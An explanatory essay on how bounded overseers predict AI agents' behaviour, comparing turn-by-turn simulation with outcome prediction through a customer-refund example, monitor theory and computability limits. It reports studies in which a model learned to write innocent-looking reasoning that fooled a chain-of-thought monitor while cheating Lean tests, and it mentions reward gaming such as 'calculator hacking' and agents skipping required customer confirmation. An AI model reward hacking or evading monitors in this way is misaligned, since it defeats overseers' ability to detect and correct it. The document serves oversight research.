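# Turn-by-turn simulation versus outcome prediction for bounded overseers

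## What is the difference between stepping through a policy and predicting its outcome?

There are two ways to work out in advance what an agent will do. Turn-by-turn simulation computes the agent's actions one at a time and feeds each into the next turn, much as a chess player works through a line of moves. Outcome prediction estimates how the episode will end without computing the turns in between. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Much of the recent work concerns AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, because the companies that deploy these models want to know what the models will do before they act, or at least before they finish.

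A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, based on the history so far. An overseer is a person or program that tries to learn what a policy does in order to judge it or act on it. Every real overseer is bounded, meaning it has limited computing steps, memory, samples or attention. Without such limits, an overseer could simulate every possible run and see both the steps and the outcome, so the choice of method would hardly matter, at least for an agent whose runs always stop.

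### A refund in ten turns

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle returns under the rules that Yao, Shinn and colleagues wrote for *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents. The agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already given an account number. It may accept a return only if the order has arrived. It must send the refund to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Before changing anything in the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes.

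A customer wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. Each turn consists of one action by the agent, either a message or a call to a software tool, and the reply to it.

1. The agent asks for the customer's email address.
2. It looks up the account.
3. It asks which order and which item the customer means.
4. It opens the order and finds that it has arrived.
5. It reads out the item and the price and asks whether they are right.
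6. It asks where the money should go.
7. It opens the customer's profile and checks that the card is the one that paid.
8. It lists the details of the return and asks for a yes.
9. It enters the return in the database.
10. It tells the customer to expect instructions by email.

A program then compares the final database entry with the one correct entry and gives a score of 1 or 0. (Yao and colleagues also check that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The example leaves that out.)

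The complete sequence of actions and replies is a run, or trajectory. A prefix is the part of a run up to a given turn, such as turns one to four. The outcome is the end result without the steps that led to it, which in this example is a correct or incorrect entry.

The agent's policy supplies only half of a run. The other half comes from the customer and the database. Write *h*ₜ for the history before turn *t*, *a*ₜ for the agent's action and *o*ₜ for the reply. If π is the policy and *E* describes how the surroundings respond, the probability of a whole run is a product over the ten turns:

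P(run) = π(*a*₁ | *h*₁) · E(*o*₁ | *h*₁, *a*₁) · … · π(*a*₁₀ | *h*₁₀) · E(*o*₁₀ | *h*₁₀, *a*₁₀)

The chance of a correct entry is the sum of P(run) over all the runs that end in a correct entry, and there can be a great many of them. In τ-bench, the database always responds to the same call in the same way, but a language model plays the customer and words its messages differently each time, so the same request leads to different conversations.

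Three overseers could assess this agent in different ways. The step simulator runs the agent with a stand-in customer and a copy of the database, feeding the result of each turn into the next until turn ten. Each simulated run sampled from the policy this way is a rollout. The end predictor estimates the chance of a correct entry at, say, 70% from the customer's request and perhaps the agent's past record, without generating any turns. The prefix reader sees the first few turns and estimates the outcome from there. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a working version of the prefix reader, in which researchers interrupt an agent after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps and ask it how likely the task is to succeed.

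If the agent habitually skips turn eight and enters returns without the customer's agreement, the step simulator's transcript will be missing the question. The end predictor's estimate stays at 70%, because the entry is the same either way. A prefix reader that stops at turn four can only guess at the fault, because it occurs later.

Simulation costs money, though. Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per task for the agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and $0.23 for the simulated customer, so a hundred rollouts of one refund would cost $61. If the agent succeeds about 60% of the time, a hundred rollouts estimate that rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. They are much less reliable for detecting rare faults. A fault that occurs once in a thousand runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in any of the hundred.

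### What the overseer sees, how it computes, and what it is after

These overseers differ in several respects, not only in how much information they have, and a study may change one of these respects without changing the others.

Stepping through a policy and predicting its outcome differ in whether the overseer observes the steps or only the end. They also differ in how the overseer computes its answer, which it can do by running the policy or by using a shortcut that avoids running it. If the agent's code contained a line refusing every refund above $50, anyone who read that line could predict, without computing any turns, that the agent would refuse to refund the $54.04 bottle. A statistical forecast from a thousand earlier refunds is also a shortcut, though a less certain one.

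Whether a method computes every step is separate from whether it observes the steps or the outcome. τ-bench runs every turn of the conversation, but its scoring mainly checks the database. An overseer could also predict a fact about the steps without running them, for example by training a classifier to forecast from the request alone whether the agent will act without the customer's confirmation.

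An overseer may care about the result or about the agent's conduct in reaching it. Yao and colleagues noticed that their score did not separate the two, since an agent could enter a return without the customer's confirmation and still get full marks. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks both. In its leading example, two agents file the same dispute for a bank customer. One tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation, as a US regulation requires in that case, and the other doesn't. The bank's records are identical in both cases. Over 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% ended with the correct result, but only 13.8% also passed the checks on conduct. A single lapse of any severity failed a run, so the 13.8% should not be read as the share of runs with tolerable conduct.

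When the correct result is that nothing changes, the outcome is very weak evidence of how the agent behaved. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent whose customer wanted to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, which the airline's rules did not allow. The agent never opened that reservation. It looked at others, then transferred the customer to a human colleague with the wrong booking number. It received full marks because the database was unchanged.

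Conduct is also harder to define than a result, because somebody has to decide which steps count, while a database entry either matches or does not. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an automatic checker took points off an airline agent that had cancelled a booking correctly but had not reopened the record afterwards to confirm the cancellation. Whether that is a fault depends on the procedure the agent is expected to follow. An overseer that simulates every turn still needs such a standard to judge whether the agent behaved well.

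### Where the word co-simulation comes from

To step through the refund, an overseer has to advance the agent, the customer and the database together. Engineers call this co-simulation. *Co-simulation*, a survey by Gomes, Thule and colleagues, defines it as using several simulators to jointly produce the behaviour of a larger system. Each simulator is a black box that takes inputs and gives outputs. A separate program, the orchestrator, controls how simulated time advances in each simulator and passes outputs from one to another as inputs. The technique suits projects whose parts come from different suppliers, who may be willing to share a working black box but not its design.

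Under an industry standard, MODELISAR's *Functional Mock-up Interface for Co-Simulation* (2010), the simulators exchange data only at discrete communication points and work independently in between. In the most common scheme, the orchestrator stops all the simulators at each point, collects their outputs, computes their new inputs and runs them for another step of fixed length. The simplest versions hold each input at its last value until the next exchange, which introduces an error because the inputs would keep changing in the physical system. This is less of a problem in a conversation, where the customer waits while the agent looks up an order, so the turns are natural communication points.

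Gomes and colleagues also distinguish running a process from taking a shortcut to its result, calling the first operational and the second translational. To find out how a weight on a spring will move, one can have a computer advance the weight in small steps (operational) or solve the equation to get a formula for its position at any time (translational).

The step simulator advances an agent turn by turn alongside everyone the agent deals with, which could fairly be called "incremental co-simulation." That is not an established term for overseeing agents, and there is no body of research under that name, so the evidence has to come from several fields: computability and information theory, game theory, work on simulated customers, and experiments on predicting and monitoring AI agents. Researchers in each field hold different things fixed, so a result from one may not carry over to another.

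### Simulated runs and real ones

Much of that evidence concerns overseers that monitor runs as they happen. A monitor of the refund conversation sees a real customer's steps and only has to read them. The step simulator works on a run that has not happened and may never happen, so it has to generate the customer's steps itself. It can repeat the run as often as its budget allows without harming a customer.

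Gomes and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which is how closely a simulator follows its model, from validity, which is how closely the model follows the real system. An overseer that has the agent's actual policy can compute the agent's side with perfect accuracy and still get a misleading run if its model of the customer is invalid.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customer conversations at the digital bank Nubank. In the simulation, synthetic customers talked to the bank's card-delivery agent, and the agent's tool calls returned made-up results. The synthetic customers wrote far too much, staying within fifty words in 22.4% of conversations, compared with 89.0% for real customers. Bank staff reading unlabelled transcripts correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones. Even so, the simulation correctly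 picked out the best and worst of four versions of the agent, though it swapped the middle two. Four versions are few, but the result suggests that a simulation can be wrong about individual conversations and still be useful for comparing policies.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI separate the sources of error more cleanly. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a model write only the next reply. As a check, they did this with GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so the model and the conversations matched reality and only the simulated surroundings, such as the tools, could differ. Those surroundings accounted for the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming rewards. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000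 replies and later counted 35.2. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the surroundings, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

Evidence about watching a real run applies only partly to simulation. It can show how much the steps help an overseer that already has them, but not how hard they are to produce or whether simulated steps resemble real ones closely enough to be useful. Simulation also differs from watching when chance plays a role, because a monitor follows the actual run whose outcome is in question, while a rollout is another draw from the same policy. A hundred rollouts may show that 60% of such refunds end well without showing whether this customer's refund will.

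### Terms from neighbouring fields

Researchers usually report a failure predictor's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a predictor whose estimated probabilities of failure are all far too high can still score 1.

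The figure depends heavily on which runs are in the pool. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at a run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, correctly ranks 81 of the 100 pairs of a failure and a success. It ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.900. Within either task it scores 0.500. The effect also occurs outside toy examples. The paper cites earlier work in which a predictor that used only fixed features of the task reached 0.841 before the agent had started. In the refund example, an end predictor could likewise score well by identifying which requests are hard.

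Game theory applies when the agent also models its overseer. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), both get 2 if they cooperate. Whatever the other does, a player who switches to defecting raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. Both players therefore defect, and each gets 1.

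Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so cooperation is an equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. But adding even a comment to one program's code ends the cooperation. Programs that run their opponents instead of comparing text avoid this problem, but two that naively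 simulate each other may never finish.

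## Can an overseer that sees more learn less?

An overseer with unlimited computing power never does worse by seeing the steps as well as the outcome. The transcript of the ten-turn refund includes the final database entry, so the overseer can always judge from that entry alone.

The general version of this is the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. If A affects C only through B, then I(A;B) ≥ I(A;C). Here A is the agent's rule about asking for consent, B is the full run, and C is the outcome. Because the outcome is a summary of the run, it cannot contain more information about the rule than the run does. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) points out that the inequality assumes a perfectly rational observer.

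The statistician David Blackwell proved a matching result about decisions in the early 1950s. In his ordering, evidence B ranks above evidence C if someone could produce C from B by discarding or blurring detail. An overseer that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected payoff does at least as well with the higher-ranked evidence, whatever it has to decide.

Both arguments assume that the overseer gets the steps without using any resources, that the steps are correct, and that it understands them perfectly. A bounded overseer may have to spend resources on the steps, may get some of them wrong, and may misread them.

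### Misreading the extra detail

*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example in which a small misreading of the evidence is enough to make seeing more harmful. Its numbers can be applied to an overseer that must approve or reject a run. The overseer gains 20 by approving if the agent behaved properly and loses 30 if it didn't. Rejecting yields 0, so approving is better only when the chance of proper conduct is above 3/5. Before the overseer sees any evidence, that chance is 1/2.

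Suppose a check of the outcome passes two-thirds of runs. Three-quarters of the passing runs are proper, and none of the failing runs are. A check of the steps splits the passing runs equally into "doubtful" runs, which have a 5/8 chance of being proper, and "clean" runs, which have a 7/8 chance. With either check, a Bayesian overseer approves every passing run and earns an average of 5 per run.

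Suppose an overseer is too cautious and moves its belief only half as far as the evidence warrants. After a pass on the outcome check, its belief is 5/8, so it approves and still earns 5. With the step check, its belief is 11/16 after a clean run, which it approves, but only 9/16 after a doubtful one, which it wrongly rejects. Its average earnings fall to about 4.58. This overseer does worse with the step check even though that check includes all the information in the outcome check and more.

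Overreacting is more dangerous. If a signal justifies a belief of 9/16 and the overseer moves to 5/8, it approves runs that it should reject. In Whitmeyer's example, it loses about 1.67 per run on average, whereas it would have lost nothing with no evidence. He proves that among rules that distort Bayesian beliefs in a fixed way, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

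### Information that a bounded overseer can use

Misreading is one problem, and lack of computing power is another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a set 𝒱 of prediction rules that the observer is able to run. Write H(Y|X) with a subscript 𝒱 for the lowest average surprise about Y that any rule in 𝒱 achieves after seeing X, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the rule gave to the true Y. The usable information in X is the drop in surprise that X brings about:

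I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y) − H𝒱(Y|X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller 𝒱, the data processing inequality fails. An encrypted message carries as much ordinary information as its plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information by computation alone.

Simulation is valuable for the same reason. An overseer that has the code of a deterministic agent, and of everything the agent interacts with, already has all the information that determines the outcome. Running the turns adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it may be the only way a bounded overseer can find out how the run ends. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the same problem, that the classical measures of information assume observers with unlimited computing power.

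Usable information is never negative if the observer can ignore its input, a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. An overseer that can ignore the steps, and knows when it should, therefore keeps the unlimited overseer's guarantee. Knowing when is difficult because the overseer has to learn from examples which rule works best. Xu and colleagues' guarantees for learning from data weaken as the set of rules grows richer and the examples fewer. With thirty labelled refunds, a rule that uses every step may fit a coincidence that a rule based on the final entry could not represent.

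### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it to guess what is coming. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much this can help. They use four variables:

- X is the request.
- Z is the reasoning the model writes in response.
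- O is the output that follows.
- Y is an attribute of the output that the monitor wants to predict, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The monitor sees X and Z but not O, much like a prefix reader. Let δ be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads X and Z, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only X. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

where I(Y;Z|X) is the average amount that Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The gain cannot be negative because the best monitor can ignore Z. It has a ceiling because Z helps only by shifting the probabilities of Y away from what X alone suggested, and a small amount of information permits only a small shift. With 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points. For a yes-or-no attribute the ceiling stops being informative at 0.125 nats, since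 it then allows a gain of 50 points and guessing already gets half the cases right.

High accuracy requires much more information than modest accuracy. If the request leaves both values of a yes-or-no attribute equally likely, the reasoning must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. The information must also be about the attribute being predicted. An agent's reasoning could reveal exactly how it will word its message to the customer without indicating whether it will wait for the customer to say yes.

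These limits apply to an ideal monitor. A real one works with approximations, which Anwar and colleagues separate. The policy π(O|X,Z) gives the true probabilities of each output, and the monitor has its own estimate of them, q(O|X,Z). The correct judgement of an output is g(Y|X,O), and the monitor's own judgement is v(Y|X,O). Its accuracy falls short of the ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where

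ε ≤ E[KL(π(O|X,Z) ‖ q(O|X,Z))] + E[KL(g(Y|X,O) ‖ v(Y|X,O))]

E is an average over the requests, reasoning and outputs that occur. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as the approximation gives less weight to what tends to happen. The left term is the information gap, which measures how badly the monitor mispredicts the policy. The right term is the elicitation error, which measures how badly the monitor misjudges an output even when it knows the output.

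A monitor that uses the policy itself to predict outputs has q = π, so its information gap is zero, but the elicitation error remains. The same is true of a step simulator that runs the agent's actual policy. It may correctly predict that the agent will enter the return without asking, but still rate that action as acceptable. Since the formula gives only a ceiling, removing the information gap lowers the worst case but doesn't guarantee any particular improvement.

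In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a real monitor fell far below the ideal. They trained a model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The task reward required only that the result compile, so the model could cheat with an empty statement. The model also earned reward when a monitor reading its reasoning found no cheating, and it learned to write reasoning that looked genuine. By the end, 98.4% of its outputs were cheats, and the monitor was right 0.79% of the time. Answering "cheat" every time, without reading the reasoning, would have been right in about 98% of cases. But the monitor judged each transcript separately and didn't know how often the model cheated, so in practice it couldn't choose to ignore what it read.

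A weak monitor can also do better with less information. A monitor that sees the output has all the ordinary information about Y, but a weak one may find it easier to spot a cheat in plain-language reasoning than in the finished code. Anwar and colleagues prove that monitoring the reasoning works better if its advantage in usable information exceeds both monitors' remaining errors. It works worst when much of the output is still undecided after the reasoning ends. For instance, a model may describe a correct recursive algorithm, but whether the program crashes depends on how the model later writes the code that passes a large matrix between functions.

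### Small errors over many turns

A simulator has to produce the steps that a monitor only reads, and its errors compound. Suppose the agent is deterministic and a simulator matches its action on each turn with probability 0.99, independently of the other turns. The simulator then reproduces a 50-turn run exactly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same arithmetic for models that carry out long tasks. With accuracy *p* per step, the chance of a perfect run falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps for *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5.

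An inexact run can still end correctly. If the simulated agent asks about the order in different words, the refund is unaffected, and if it opens the wrong order, it may notice and open the right one. Errors can also cancel out across runs if the simulator turns about as many successes into failures as failures into successes. But a single error can also make the outcome wrong. If the simulated database wrongly shows at turn four that the bottle hasn't arrived, the simulated agent will refuse the refund even if every later turn is faithful to the agent's policy.

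If half of the inexact runs still end with the correct outcome, the simulator gets the outcome right in about 80% of 50-turn runs (60.5% plus half of 39.5%). A predictor that is right 85% of the time would beat it without simulating any turns. At 200 turns, the simulator's accuracy drops to about 57%, which is little better than guessing when success and failure are equally likely.

Experiments are needed to tell how forgiving real tasks are. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate an agent's environment, while real agents chose the actions. They measured how often the simulator's next reply exactly matched the real one when it was given the real history up to that point. They then let agents complete whole tasks inside the simulation and repeated the same actions in the real environment. The table gives the results for one simulator, with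 success rates averaged over seven agents.

| Environment | Next reply exactly right | Success when acting in the real environment | Success when repeating simulated actions | Ratio of the success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
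| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The simulator was less exact in TextWorld than in WebShop, but its runs held up much better. This is partly because TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, so an inexact reply is often harmless. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) therefore proposes judging a simulator by whether the agent makes the same decision it would in the real environment, rather than by whether the text looks similar.

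Success inside a simulation is weak evidence on its own. GPT-4o-mini won every simulated TextWorld game, but only 69% of its winning action sequences worked in the real game. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* that a simulator can go wrong by losing track of earlier actions. For example, deleting a file may print nothing, but trying to open it ten turns later should fail. A simulator that doesn't track the deletion will let the agent open the file. Their simulator keeps an explicit record of such changes and consults notes drawn from past runs. When replayed in the real environment, actions that agents chose inside this simulator remained valid more often than those chosen inside ordinary prompted simulators.

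Whether errors fade or grow depends on the system. When the state is a set of numbers and each step can multiply an existing error by up to *L*, with *L* above 1, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the error after *H* steps as roughly ε*L*ᴴ/(*L* − 1), where ε is the error added at each step. With *L* = 1.1, the error after fifty steps can be more than a thousand times ε. If each step instead shrinks existing errors by a tenth, the total never exceeds ten times ε. An agent that rereads the order before acting has a similar effect, because rereading removes earlier errors.

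The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues gave models a trivial task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but among those that answered without reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the history, later accuracy dropped further. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. A language model that simulates an agent also reads its own earlier output, so 0.99 on the first turn may drop on later turns.

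Training on whole runs offers some protection. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies imitators that learn to give high probability to a deterministic expert's recorded actions. It bounds the distance between the imitator's runs and the expert's. The bound shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows and has no separate term for their length. Longer runs leave more room for error, but they also provide more examples to learn from. However, the bound also depends on the number of candidate policies, which can grow with run length if each turn may follow its own rule.

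### Many short runs or a few long ones

Even with a perfect simulator, an overseer can simulate only a limited number of turns. Suppose the limit is 10,000 turns, and the overseer is looking for a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, each 100 turns long. It can simulate 100 full runs, the first ten turns of 1,000 runs, or a mixture. The chance of missing the fault depends on when in a run it appears.

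| How the overseer spends 10,000 turns | Chance of missing a 1% fault that shows by turn 10 | Chance of missing a 1% fault that shows only at turn 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 full runs | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 prefixes of ten turns | 0.004% | 100% |
| 50 full runs and 500 prefixes | 0.4% | 61% |

The prefixes will almost certainly catch a fault that shows by turn ten, but they will miss any that shows later. Full runs catch the fault 63% of the time whether it shows early or late, so the prefixes are the better choice only if the overseer is more than about 63% sure that the fault would show by turn ten.

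Statisticians have studied the same choice when estimating a policy's average score. Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2023) show in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* that when later scores count for less, cutting many runs short gives a tighter guarantee on the estimate than running them all to the end. Their method still needs at least one full-length run to avoid bias.

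A follow-up paper, *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (Poiani, Metelli and colleagues, 2024), expresses the variance of the estimate as a sum over turns, Σ *f*ₜ/*n*ₜ, where *n*ₜ is the number of runs that reach turn *t*, and *f*ₜ combines how much the score at that turn varies with how closely it is tied to later scores. If the whole score arrives at the end, as in the refund example, a truncated run contributes nothing, so the overseer should use only full runs. If only the score on turn one varies, simulating later turns does not improve the estimate.

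An overseer usually can't tell in advance which case it faces. Poiani and colleagues therefore divide the budget into batches. They begin with full runs, estimate which turns account for the uncertainty, and use that estimate to set the lengths of the runs in the next batch.

### Which limits reverse the ranking

Even with limited computing power, an overseer that already has an accurate run does at least as well as one that sees only the outcome, as long as it can ignore the steps when they confuse it and use the outcome instead.

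Limited attention removes that fallback, because a reader who loses track of a long transcript may not notice. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of different lengths. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. More computation can help. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had models judge individual steps of agent runs. In the longest quarter of runs, a Gemini model did substantially worse without extended reasoning but stayed fairly stable with it.

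A shortage of labelled examples can also favour looking only at the outcome, since an overseer needs more examples to learn what many steps mean than to learn what one result means. A simulator's errors can favour predicting the outcome directly, if the runs are long enough and the task leaves so little room for error that a direct forecast is right more often.

A tight budget for turns has a less predictable effect. The overseer should simulate short prefixes if trouble starts early in a run and complete runs if it starts late. If it wants only a success rate and has good records of similar runs, it may do best not to simulate at all.

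## When can the end be known without running the steps?

No method of predicting how a run ends without running the steps works for every agent. The proof gives a way to build, for any given predictor, an agent whose outcome that predictor fails to predict.

### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose a predictor, F, takes any agent's code and a customer's request, and outputs either "refund" or "refuse". A programmer can write an agent that handles each request in three steps:

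1. It obtains a copy of its own code, which a standard theorem guarantees a program can do.
2. It runs F on that code and the request.
3. If F outputs "refund", the agent refuses. If F outputs "refuse", the agent pays.

Whatever F outputs about this agent is wrong. A better predictor doesn't help, because the programmer can build the same kind of agent around it. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits.

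The recipe needs an agent that has a copy of F and enough computing power to run it. If F takes a million steps and the shop cuts the agent off after 10,000, the agent has to act before it has an answer to contradict. F can then simulate the agent until the cut-off and be right every time. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an overseer with much more computing power than the agent.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops, a task now known as the halting problem. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Alan Turing used a construction of this kind in 1936. In the 1950s, Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs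 have or none do. Rice's theorem covers questions such as "Does this agent ever refund more than $50?"

Both theorems rule out a single method that is right about all programs, but a method can still be right about some. An overseer can prove the answer for a particular agent if its code contains a line that refuses every refund above $50. The overseer can also require developers to write agents in a restricted language that makes such proofs easy, or use a method that sometimes returns "don't know". If every run has a deadline, the overseer can simulate the agent until that deadline. AI agents usually have a limit on turns, so the practical obstacle is the amount of computation the simulation needs.

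### Processes with no known fast route

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns extended the diagonal argument to programs with a time limit. Suppose a predictor could work out what any program does in its first T steps while using far fewer than T steps. The contrary agent could run that predictor on itself, do the opposite of what it predicted, and still finish within T steps, so the predictor would be wrong. This argument underlies the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some yes-or-no questions about an input of length *n* can be answered in about *n*³ steps, but no program can answer them for every input in *n*² steps. The theorem concerns the hardest cases and doesn't show that a given refund agent is one of them.

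An overseer with many machines can easily finish some tasks sooner by dividing the work among them, even if the total work stays the same. To add 1,024 numbers, the machines can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Dividing the work is harder when each step depends on the last. Complexity theorists call a problem P-complete if an ordinary computer can solve it in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, and a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every other problem solvable in a polynomial number of steps.

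Predicting Rule 110 is provably P-complete. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells holding 0 or 1 that all update together, each according to its own value and its neighbours'. Most theorists believe the conjecture, usually written P ≠ NC, that P-complete problems have no fast parallel method.

Cryptographers have put the apparent lack of a shortcut to use. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. Their puzzle takes a number *a* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. As *Time-lock puzzles* (2023) sets out, the maker hides the message's key K by publishing *a*, *t*, *n* and

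C = K + *a*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

A solver who wants K has to do the squarings in order, because each one uses the previous result. The maker, who knows *p* and *q*, can skip them by first reducing the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *a* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* = 77 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60. The exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Someone without the primes would reach the same answer in ten steps, computing 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The values repeat so soon only because the numbers are tiny. Real puzzles use an *n* hundreds of digits long. Whether an overseer can take the shortcut depends on whether it knows the primes.

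Anyone who can factor *n* can use the puzzle maker's shortcut and skip the repeated squaring. Cryptographers have proved that, for a restricted class of algorithms, finding any speed-up is as hard as factoring. For algorithms in general, they only conjecture that there is no faster route, and proving that parallel machines can't provide one would also prove P ≠ NC. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated the people who had just solved a puzzle of this kind that he had set two decades earlier. They did every squaring, but faster than he had expected.

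### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram made a much broader claim in the 1980s. As *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) puts it, no one can predict the outcome of a sufficiently sophisticated process with less computational effort than the process itself uses. Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible.

The end state of some simple systems can be calculated without running the steps. In one cellular automaton, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. If the automaton starts with a single 1, only two cells hold a 1 after 1,024 steps, one 1,024 places to the left of the start and the other 1,024 places to the right. A short formula gives this result without computing the rows in between. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Wolfram conjectured that most systems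 have no such formula.

The claim is a thesis rather than a theorem, partly because it is hard to define. Ordinary complexity theory doesn't supply a definition. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that the theory classifies problems over all their inputs, while Wolfram asks about one system from one starting state. The paper also cites Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no best algorithm, so for them there is no "least effort" to compare with the effort of running the process.

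In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) treat a system as irreducible if every computation of its *n*th state follows approximately the same path as the simulation. They prove that no computation of such a system's *n*th state can be faster than simulating it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) argues that requiring a computation to go through exactly the same steps would be too fragile, because a program might reach step *n* through steps that each differ slightly from the system's own, and that should not count as a shortcut. The proof does not establish which systems meet the condition. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* raises the possibility, taken from earlier work, that the answer may depend on how the problem is written down.

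*A Functorial Perspective* offers another definition, in which a process is irreducible if going from A to C takes as much computation as going from A to B and then from B to C. It also argues, by diagonalisation, that every system that can run arbitrary programs is irreducible. This is right for a predictor that has to handle every starting state. But these systems also have easy starting states, including programs that stop at once, and an overseer may only care about those.

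Nothing in this literature shows that AI agents are irreducible in general. Running on hardware that can execute arbitrary programs doesn't make an agent irreducible, because a program that always refuses refunds can run on the same hardware, and its decision can be known without running it.

### Being sure of the winner but not of the moves

Knowing what an agent is trying to achieve can make the end easier to predict than the steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would steer the game towards positions it ranked highly.

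A much stronger player's moves must be hard to predict. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could name all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making them. The result is easier to predict because the player chooses each move for its effect on the result. Many sequences of moves lead to a win, and if the opponent blocks one, the player takes another, so a spectator who predicts the wrong moves can still predict the right winner.

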